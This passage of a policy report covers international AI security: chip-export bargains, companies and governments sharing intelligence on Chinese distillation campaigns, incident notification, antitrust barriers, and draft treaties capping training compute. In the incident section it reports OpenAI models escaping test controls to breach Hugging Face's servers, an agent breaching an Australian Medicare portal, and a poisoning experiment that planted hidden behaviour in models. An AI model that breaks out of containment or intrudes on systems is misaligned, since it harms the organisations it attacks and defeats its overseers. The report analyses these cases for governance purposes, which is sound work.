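Two proposals would give other countries a formal place in such a bargain. The more detailed one, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), describes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its members to export nuclear material to states that do not accept international safeguards. Members of the agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its AI safeguards. A state that later complied could buy again.

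The safeguards would grow out of national rules on risk assessment, testing and security, and Belfield suggests that governments could harmonize RAND's security levels as part of them. Chip tracking would start with a registry that gives each chip an identity number. At first, as few as six companies would need to report to it. Then a chain of custody would make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would make random checks. Later chips would have features that report the chip's location or shut it down if it doesn't get regular approval. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded question and time the answer. A chip that should be in Germany but is in China would answer tens of milliseconds late.

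Belfield argues that this is feasible because only five countries, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, control the chip supply chain. Many steps in that chain depend on a single company, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. States would join to keep their access to chips and because they would not want a country with lax rules to become a "compute haven" that undercuts them.

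*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal on defense. It calls for the United States and its closest partners to assess what hostile governments and other dangerous actors could do with the most advanced models. They would do this together because the talent, chips and cloud services behind AI are spread across many countries. The paper also proposes a larger circle of producer and supplier states around this small coalition, with a suppliers' group, and beyond that an organization that serves the wider world. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since accepted a senior post at Anthropic.

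### How far the bargain reaches

All these schemes depend on buyers having no other source of chips. Few governments would admit American-accredited auditors if they could get the chips elsewhere on easier terms. Belfield judged in 2024 that a Chinese supply chain for such chips was years if not decades away, and that stockpiles lose their value quickly as new generations arrive. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned companies of the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, so a Chinese alternative of some kind already existed. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given level of ability. Strict terms encourage both Chinese alternatives and better algorithms, so the bargain is worth most if governments use it early.

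A bargain that one government can change on its own is also a weak basis for investment. An operator who began building a windowless data center in January 2025 to qualify for more chips would have lost that incentive by May. In June 2026 a single letter cut off hundreds of millions of users within hours. The United States would still control Nvidia's exports under an agreement, but members could get notice, stated reasons and a common procedure for judging whether a country complies, none of which the EU had when it lost access to Mythos.

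The Diffusion Rule placed no security duty on a developer that kept its weights in American data centers and did not seek trusted status. A British company would have had to protect its copy of a model better than the law required of the American company that made it, and a thief could have gone after the less protected original. Belfield's version is better here because members would have to regulate their own developers first. It would still divide the world into countries that set the terms and countries that need permission, which is the standard complaint against the nuclear treaty. Belfield expects Gulf states in particular to resent this.

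Under the Diffusion Rule, a Chinese company could not have earned chips by improving its security, because its application would have faced a presumption of denial whatever it did. The export rules therefore give Chinese developers no reason to protect their models, although a terrorist could misuse a stolen Chinese model as easily as an American one. Under Belfield's agreement, China could qualify if others could verify its assurances. But he thinks a regime of American allies without China is more likely, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and fears of Chinese espionage.

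## Sharing information about attacks among companies and governments

Foreign companies had to change their buildings and staff to get chips under the export rules. Sharing a warning about an attack is much easier and can help within hours. Competing banks share threat intelligence (information on who is attacking, how, and what signs to look for) so that an attack that fails at one bank is also blocked at the next. AI developers have the same reason to share it. They do so through three routes, each with its own obstacles.

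| Route | What passes along it | Main channels | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between companies | Signs of an attack, software flaws, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Antitrust law, rivalry, small membership |
| Between a company and its government | Incident reports in one direction, classified warnings in the other | Security agencies and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Secrecy rules, liability, fear of disclosure |
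| Between countries | Joint advisories, diplomatic messages, notice of breaches | Intelligence partnerships, AI safety institutes, embassies | Distrust, export controls, no duty to notify |

A chart by the Frontier Model Forum separates information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority after the event and within a set time. California, New York and the European Union now require some incident reports, but most other sharing is voluntary.

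### The companies' own channel

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the six companies signed an agreement on what information to share with one another. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats, such as a suspected attacker or a method of attack; and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had shared information on all three, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Although this is the Forum's description of its own work, it shows that direct competitors can exchange such material under existing law.

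The channel has only six members, all American companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that they do not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any startup. If Google discovers a new method attackers use to steal AI researchers' credentials, the agreement gets the warning to Anthropic but not to Mistral in Paris or Naver in South Korea.

### What American companies alleged

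Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, has been the Forum's hardest problem. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that people in the field largely regard it as legitimate, provided nobody uses another company's model to build a commercial competitor. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute concerns customers who hide their identities, break a developer's terms of service and train rival models on the answers they get from its models.

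After the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether it had extracted large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still doing so with increasingly sophisticated methods. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting data from its models, and Google reported a rise in attempts to extract its models' abilities.

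Anthropic gave the most concrete evidence. It linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Hundreds of fraudulent accounts had targeted skills such as reasoning, coding and computer use.

A developer can see who sends questions, from where and how often, but not what a customer does with the answers, so the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a Chinese model gained from an American one. If an exchange averages a thousand tokens, 3.4 million exchanges come to 3.4 billion tokens. That is tiny beside the trillions used in a large model's early training, but it is a lot for the later stage, when developers use selected examples to teach a model to reason and use tools. The effect could therefore be large or modest. In April the three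 American companies had still not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times.

That report also revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Each company sees only its own part of a campaign, so an operator who spreads a million questions over several thousand accounts at three companies may look to each of them like many ordinary customers. Just Security cites a list of useful clues from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The list includes account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts.

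A hash is a short string of characters that a computer derives from a text. The same text always gives the same string, and it is hard to work back from the string to the text. Two companies can compare hashes to find out whether both received the same odd question, without showing each other what their customers write. Changing one word produces a different string, so a careful attacker can avoid a match by rewording the question. Patterns of behavior are harder to disguise but are less certain evidence.

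### Washington takes up the complaint

On 23 April 2026 the White House published a memo by Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy. Kratsios accused China of campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. PC Gamer reports that the government would share what it knew with American AI companies and help them coordinate, and that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander". The State Department told its diplomats around the world to raise the matter with their foreign counterparts, according to TechRadar.

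Sharing information was the easy part of the plan because it penalized no one. Uren's (2026) security newsletter, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the announcement "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that Chinese developers would be afraid. Diplomacy also held the government back. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that President Trump was preparing for a trip to Beijing in May. In June, Collins's (2026) *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* reported that officials had nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology, but decided against it to avoid raising tensions.

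US officials took a harder line in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that American technology shares fell after the release, much as they had because of DeepSeek. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build the model, and that the company had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said financial sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for such firms, and officials said investigations were possible.

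The dates limit how much Moonshot can have taken from Fable 5. The model was on sale for only three days before the June export order, which the government lifted on 30 June, and Kimi K3 was already out when Kratsios spoke in July. A few weeks would be enough to collect examples for the last stage of training, but probably not enough for Fable 5 to account for most of Kimi K3's abilities.

The National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, made the most detailed accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the accusations against each company. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes GPT, Google makes Gemini and Musk's company makes Grok.

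| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT since mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning data, and an attempt to manipulate Anthropic's programming tool |
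| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding skills from late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy, a stronger claim than the American companies had made. They were more cautious in writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarizes the agencies' view as tacit encouragement without direction. On that account, the companies are commercial actors whose results their government welcomes, so they fall between the state and non-state attackers on RAND's scale.

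### The replies from China

Moonshot denied the July accusation and told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", said the allegations had no factual or legal basis, and threatened countermeasures. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

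The ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*. This may well be true, but most Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company can run a copy on its own computers without the deception that the American agencies describe, such as false accounts. China's charge of double standards has more force when applied to training data, since artists, authors and publishers are suing American developers for training on their work without permission, as CyberScoop notes.

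Governments outside the dispute have little evidence with which to judge the accusation. The companies' records could support it, but publishing them would show distillers how the companies detect distillation. An ally with a security agreement might see the evidence in confidence. Most countries cannot see it, so whether they believe the accusation depends on how much they trust the United States.

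### What the sharing achieved

By September the American agencies could list which company had targeted which model and how the operators had hidden their requests. They could hardly have learned this from one developer's records, and the list includes Grok, whose owner is outside the Forum. The government therefore probably combined information that the companies could not have combined through their own channel.

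But the campaigns continued after the joint detection work had begun. The alleged distillation of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 took place in mid-2026. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. He also said that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

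The threatened penalties had not arrived by mid-October, when Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no Entity List action over distillation. That month, Anthropic introduced new defenses on its own, including a limit on editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes a model's reasoning harder to extract (Zhou, 2026). Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, regards direct extraction as fairly easy to stop. But a distiller can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, and the developer may never notice.

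*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited sources who said that both American measures were threatening Chinese developers' progress. Moonshot expected its major releases, usually six months apart, to come a year or more apart if it lost all access to computing power abroad. That forecast concerns chips, so it does not measure the effect of better distillation detection.

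Sharing suspicions can also harm ordinary customers. The agencies suggested that developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. If companies exchange lists of suspects, one company's mistake could affect that customer at all of them.

### When the AI company is the source of the attack

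The Forum's agreement mainly concerns attacks on AI companies and misuse of their models. But in the summer of 2026, AI companies' own models attacked other organizations. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

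No international arrangement required OpenAI to tell Australia. Companies report incidents to the AI Office in Brussels under the European code and to the state under California's law. Australia was one of the 18 countries behind the 2023 security guidelines, but the guidelines don't require any reporting.

The second case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that, during an internal security test, OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the platform's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of the platform's servers and reached some internal data.

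Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, gives Reuters' reconstruction of the timeline. The agent first tried to leave its test environment around 9 July, and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's staff found clues in their own records on the weekend of 18 July, and the two companies first spoke around 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day.

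A duty to notify would not have helped Hugging Face much, because even New York's 72-hour limit is of little use to a victim if the company responsible has not noticed what its model did. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A useful rule would therefore have to require developers to monitor their own agents closely and report what they find. Hugging Face is also not a member of the Forum, so the industry's channel would not have reached it.

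Axios reports that in the weeks after OpenAI came forward, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Companies that recheck their records after a competitor's disclosure may find incidents they had missed, which is a good reason to tell everyone, including other governments, instead of only the organization affected.

An international rule on such notices could be short. Each country would name one office to receive them. If a developer had good reason to suspect that its model had entered a system in that country, it would have to notify the office and the system's owner within a few days. At first, the developer would only need to report which system the model entered, when, and whether it took data. It could withhold how the model got in until the owner had fixed the vulnerability.

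### Proposals for a permanent center

Specialists rank information sharing among the top priorities for AI security. For *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and refined the results in a workshop. They ranked possible priorities separately for importance and cost-effectiveness. Information and incident sharing came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It was one of the few priorities in the top ten on both lists.

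The ranking records informed opinion and does not measure how many attacks sharing prevents. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and they disclose examples of recommendations that could bring it business. Information sharing is not among them, so there is less reason to doubt its ranking than the high ranking of security audits.

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, modeled on those that already serve American industries such as water and banking. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want the Department of Homeland Security to set it up so that developers and national security agencies can exchange threat intelligence. They are mainly concerned about sabotage of models. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behavior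 in models of every size tested. Several developers may well train on the same public web pages, so a company that finds such documents could warn the others before their models learn the same behavior.

The existing centers also show that this approach can send warnings to organizations that have little use for them. Two days after the September advisory appeared, WaterISAC, the water industry's center, passed it on to its members (*Joint Advisory*, 2026). A water utility can do little with the warning because it has no frontier model to protect from distillation.

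Hersman (2026), a former head of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, calls for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Developers and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information there, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The agencies know which groups are trying to obtain such weapons, and the developers see what people ask their models. Companies would share suspicious patterns and dangerous prompts, but no identifiable user records. The center would have no role in law enforcement, and officials could not use what they learned there to punish a company.

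*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) argues that improving existing trusted channels is faster than building new institutions, and that these channels should carry only information that somebody can act on. Meserole runs one such channel, the Forum, so he has an interest in this view. His argument is persuasive for information about jailbreaks and signs of hacking, which the Forum already handles. It is less persuasive for classified warnings, because the Forum lacks secure facilities of the kind Hersman describes and leaves out most of the world's developers.

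### Antitrust law and its limits

American companies most often blame antitrust law for how little they share. Agreements between rivals are suspect under that law, and a company that loses a case can owe large damages. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months.

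The United States has eased antitrust concerns about information sharing before. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies were still worried, and in 2015 Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. That law does not cover AI risks such as distillation.

A bill that senators and representatives from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026 would fill the gap. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could exchange information and assistance on six kinds of danger, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. They could also agree to delay a model if they told the Justice Department first. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith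 and only for security purposes, and the Justice Department could still ask a court to stop it.

The bill might not settle the most important question for distillation, which is whether companies can jointly refuse suspicious customers. It would clearly let companies tell one another which accounts look suspicious, and each could then decide alone whether to close them. But its protection for sharing does not extend to boycotts, and a joint decision to refuse those customers might count as one.

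On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter analysis written by ChatGPT, concludes that the plaintiffs will find it hard to show that customers have already been harmed. Although the case has little to do with warnings about hackers, it shows that government guidance would not be a complete defense, because private parties can sue regardless of what the agencies have promised.

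Others think the legal danger is exaggerated. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Miller, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who discussed coordinated delays opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without an exemption, which supports the view that the danger is exaggerated, at least for plain warnings. Joint decisions about whom to serve or when to release a model could harm customers, so they deserve the closer scrutiny that the bill provides. The Just Security article also concedes that rivalry may discourage cooperation, and no change in the law would remove that rivalry. People who helped shape the bill wrote the article, so they have reason to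 stress the legal obstacle.

### Liability, secrecy and stockpiled flaws

According to ArcaMax, a long-term renewal of the 2015 law was stuck in Congress in June 2026, partly because some politicians object to CISA, the agency that receives many of the reports. This uncertainty makes even ordinary sharing riskier. Hersman adds that export controls can make it illegal to share findings that would help someone build a weapon, so a cautious company is safer staying silent than giving a warning.

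Companies also worry that information they share with the government could become public or be used to punish them. Meserole asks the government to explain when the public could obtain reports that companies submit voluntarily. The new bill would keep notices of coordinated delays confidential, but not other reports to the government. By Anthropic's account, the June export order stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers about Fable 5's safeguards, so the next company to find such a weakness has reason to hesitate before telling anyone. Hersman's rule against using shared information for punishment would address this fear if companies believed it.

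Classification keeps developers from getting the warnings they need most, those about state attackers. Hersman expects security clearances to remain limited to American citizens, which rules out many of the industry's technical staff. She proposes that a small cleared group see the full intelligence and that agencies write a version without the secret details for everyone else. An engineer can block a server address without knowing which spy reported the planned intrusion. But a warning is harder to evaluate without its source, and a security team may ignore one that would require shutting down a training run.

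Sharing information about attacks is harder between countries than within one. Hersman thinks a jointly run international center would take too long to negotiate. She would rather link national centers, starting with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. That would serve countries that already trust one another, but South Korea and France, which have frontier developers, do not belong to the Five Eyes.

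The United States has shared less about distillation than about espionage, even with allies. In August 2025, CISA and its American and international partners issued an advisory on Chinese state hackers. Three American agencies signed the advisory on distillation without international partners, although they called for sharing information with allied nations. Allies may have had no evidence to add. They may also see the copying of American products as a commercial dispute, whereas state hackers in their telephone networks threaten them directly.

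Governments also withhold information because they want to use it. Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret for their own operations, and a flaw that lets them into a foreign data center may also exist in the software of a developer at home. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking tool stolen from the National Security Agency. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it, and outsiders cannot check most of those decisions. In China, rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. An American company that warned a Chinese supplier about a flaw would have to assume the Chinese government would learn of it within days, possibly before other users had a fix.

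Rivals can share some warnings without making themselves easier to attack. If a criminal group offered a stolen model for sale, both the United States and China would have reason to want the sale stopped, and sharing the seller's name would not help either country attack the other.

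## Treaty drafts that limit AI development, and why they depend on security

Rival governments need little trust to tell each other the name of a thief, but they would need far more to limit their own AI companies, because each would worry that the other was cheating. Researchers and advocacy groups have drafted treaties with such limits. None is in force, but the drafts go further than any government text in working out how rivals could check on each other.

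### Proposals that call for security

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023. Most would regulate every model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. That number is a rough guide to a model's abilities, and governments can check it because training needs specialized chips from a few suppliers. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The strictest is a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

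The review names three proposals that would require information security from developers above the threshold. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others want a framework convention, a treaty that states general aims and leaves the details to later protocols. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want a United Nations treaty with a global cap on computation. Robert Trager and others want an international organization that certifies countries, with certified countries restricting trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The review's reason for requiring security is that a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

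Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that gives the main role to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan. A network of these institutes would set the threshold, and public testers would examine each model above it during development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security under public oversight. Ideally the rules would also cover military models. The treaty could work only if the United States and China joined.

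Security audits are among the parts of the plan that governments could introduce soon, since other dangerous industries already have them. American inspectors check the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants, for instance. Scholefield and colleagues assign the audits to private firms because audits usually require less sensitive information than examining the inside of a model. That is plausible for basic measures such as staff training, but doubtful for protection against states, because the auditor would need a map of the network and a list of the gaps in its monitoring, both of which would be very useful to a spy. The plan also doesn't set a required level of security.

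The institutes would have to accept one another's results, because each may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The United States and China would find this hardest. At the time of the review, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did similar work.

### A draft agreement in fifteen articles

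The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization, wants to halt work toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Its researchers fear that building such a system with current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to halt this work, with fifteen articles, commentary, historical precedents and a plan for reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits.

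| Activity | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs advance notice, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and methods from an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of older models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
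| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in declared sites under monitoring |

The upper limit is lower than what developers were already using when the draft appeared. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because methods improve every year, so the same amount of computation produces more capable models. They also chose the limit on chips to fit the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The banned training runs would therefore be impractically slow for a developer with too few chips to be monitored.

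None of the fifteen articles requires a developer to protect its weights, and none forbids it to publish them. The clauses on secrecy mostly protect countries from the treaty's own inspectors and officials:

- Under Article IV, a developer must show inspectors all its training code and data, but under supervision and with a log of who looked at what. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away.
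- Under Article VII, sensitive sites may have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.
- Articles IX and X tell officials to keep secrets out of their reports where possible and to protect commercial and state secrets.
- Under Article XIII, no country gets access to a model that it did not train unless the owner agrees.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers had published the weights of many of them. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people from running these published models, so their draft bans only extensive further training. A separate list of steps that governments could take now, before any treaty, includes better security against terrorists and rogue states. In the staged plan, the United States and China would begin with joint declarations and then exchange confidential yearly reports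 on their most consequential systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities, hardware and data centers, but not its weights or algorithms. No stage adds a duty to protect the weights.

The draft would also create new places from which a model could be stolen, because the technical body could request copies during and after a monitored training run. Each copy would need as much protection as the original. The body would have to pass all information relevant to compliance to the United States and China, unfiltered. Article XIII suggests that this does not include the models themselves, but a real treaty would have to say so explicitly.

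### Why a cap on training needs security

The missing duty is a serious gap, because theft can defeat a cap without anyone breaking the limits on training. The argument has four steps:

1. A cap keeps dangerous abilities from spreading only if the models that already have them stay where they are.
2. A thief needs far fewer chips to run a model than the developer needed to train it, so limits on chips that prevent large training runs do not prevent the use of a stolen model.
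3. The cap therefore works only if developers keep their weights secure.
4. A government that has given up its own training runs will not simply take a rival's word on security, so each side must be able to check the other's.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compare five plans for halting or restricting AI. They conclude that most of the plans need both strong security and limits on publishing model weights, since the spread of models could make control impossible. One of their own plans probably depends less on security because it would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide, and rival states could easily confirm for themselves that the factories had closed.

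The draft's own numbers illustrate the difference between training a model and running it. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take 16 H100s about 200 years. The same chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each, so a thief could start running a model of that size as soon as the file arrived. A larger model would need compression or more chips. A thief could also run separate copies on small groups of chips in different cities, because the copies do not have to communicate. Large training runs are much harder to spread out, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

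A thief with only a few small groups of chips would still be limited in what they could do. Those chips might be enough to help a criminal group break into hospitals, but replacing a large research staff would take many more copies of the model, and a data center big enough to run them would be harder to hide.

A stolen model can also be trained further. The draft limits further training of older models to 10²³ operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in about ten weeks. Anyone with a model small enough to train on those chips could therefore exceed the limit within a few months, and if the chips were not monitored, only informants, spies or police would be likely to notice.

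### An early cap and a late one

How much the theft of a model would matter depends on what models can do when the cap begins. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously contribute much to creating superintelligence. If they were right, stealing one might cause other harm but would hardly undermine their treaty. They warned that once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

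In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project today needs both skilled people and chips. Once models can do the research, a thief with a stolen model and enough chips could continue the research without recruiting anyone, so the later governments adopt a cap, the more it depends on security.

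A cap also means that models must be kept secure for longer. At the current pace, a stolen model is probably outdated within a year. If nobody may train a better one, it stays among the best in the world for as long as the cap lasts, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades. The country that is behind when the cap begins also loses its lawful way to catch up. If American models were six to twelve months ahead at that point, the treaty would preserve that gap, and theft would become China's quickest way to close it.

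### Whether security can be good enough

Developers cannot yet keep out the most capable states, and the group behind the SL5 draft aims to make this possible in 2028 at the earliest. Barnett and colleagues judged that protecting model weights needs significant effort before it is ready for real use. Scher writes that corporate security "is unlikely to stand up to attacks by well-resourced state actors".

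Algorithmic insights are even harder to protect, and they weaken a cap on computation by letting developers train better models within it. If efficiency kept improving nearly threefold a year, as it has recently, then after little more than two years a model trained within the limit of 10²⁴ operations would match one that had needed 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban much of the research into such methods too. Scher cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half the innovations behind two leading models using fewer than eight H100s, too few to detect reliably. He is somewhat reassured because stolen secrets may lag behind the best methods and the state that stole them has its own reasons to guard them. Under a research ban, though, the best methods would stop improving, so stolen ones would take longer to become outdated.

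A cap would still have some value if security were weak. The United States and China both already have capable models, so a theft by one from the other would change less than the spread of a model to criminals or terrorists. Companies are also much closer to being able to stop non-state attackers than to stopping states. A cap might also make strict security less disruptive, because a company that may not train larger models has less research for security to slow and fewer employees who need access to the weights.

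Strong security also offers an alternative to a treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that if the United States could keep its chips and model weights from other countries, it could control frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. American officials who believed this would see less need to bargain with China. But China has its own frontier developers, so this approach would not work for long unless export controls also stopped them.

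### Keeping weights in a few places

Confining the weights would also let outsiders monitor how people use a model. Scher and Thiergart argue that a treaty can restrict use only if inspectors know about every running copy and every copy has the agreed safeguards, such as a filter that screens for work on weapons. If the weights never leave a few registered data centers, inspectors know which sites to check. Scher and Thiergart consider confining the weights the most promising way to monitor all use of a model and warn that it may be the only chance to do so.

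This kind of security also has to work against the government of the country that hosts the data center. A developer would probably need its own government's help to reach SL5, but a treaty partner would want to know that this government had not copied the model to a secret site. An American data center that met SL5 might keep out Chinese spies and still give China no assurance about what American officials had done with the weights. Scher and Thiergart therefore want the security to resist insiders from the country that runs the site, and suggest that countries might work on it together.

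Inspectors can count chips, but they can't reliably rule out that someone copied a model onto disks years earlier. Confinement therefore works best for a model that stays inside a monitored site from the start of training. Under the MIRI draft, the most capable models would mostly be those that companies had trained before the treaty, which are the hardest to account for.

Two alternatives are less developed. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only particular chips can read them, but those chips would have to keep their keys secret from a state. Alternatively, a central, monitored site could perform one small part of every calculation, so that a model could not run without it. This works only if a thief cannot reconstruct the missing part, and Scher and Thiergart call the idea speculative.

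### Inspectors near secrets

The fourth step of the argument is the most politically difficult, because the people who check a rival's security learn about its defenses. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. An inspector could memorize research secrets or notice which door has no camera. A list of a data center's weak points would help the inspectors' government break in later.

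In the MIRI draft, secrets could also leak through the list of approved methods. To use an unpublished technique in a monitored training run, a company would first have to get it onto the list, which would reveal it to an international body that shares what it learns with the US and Chinese governments.

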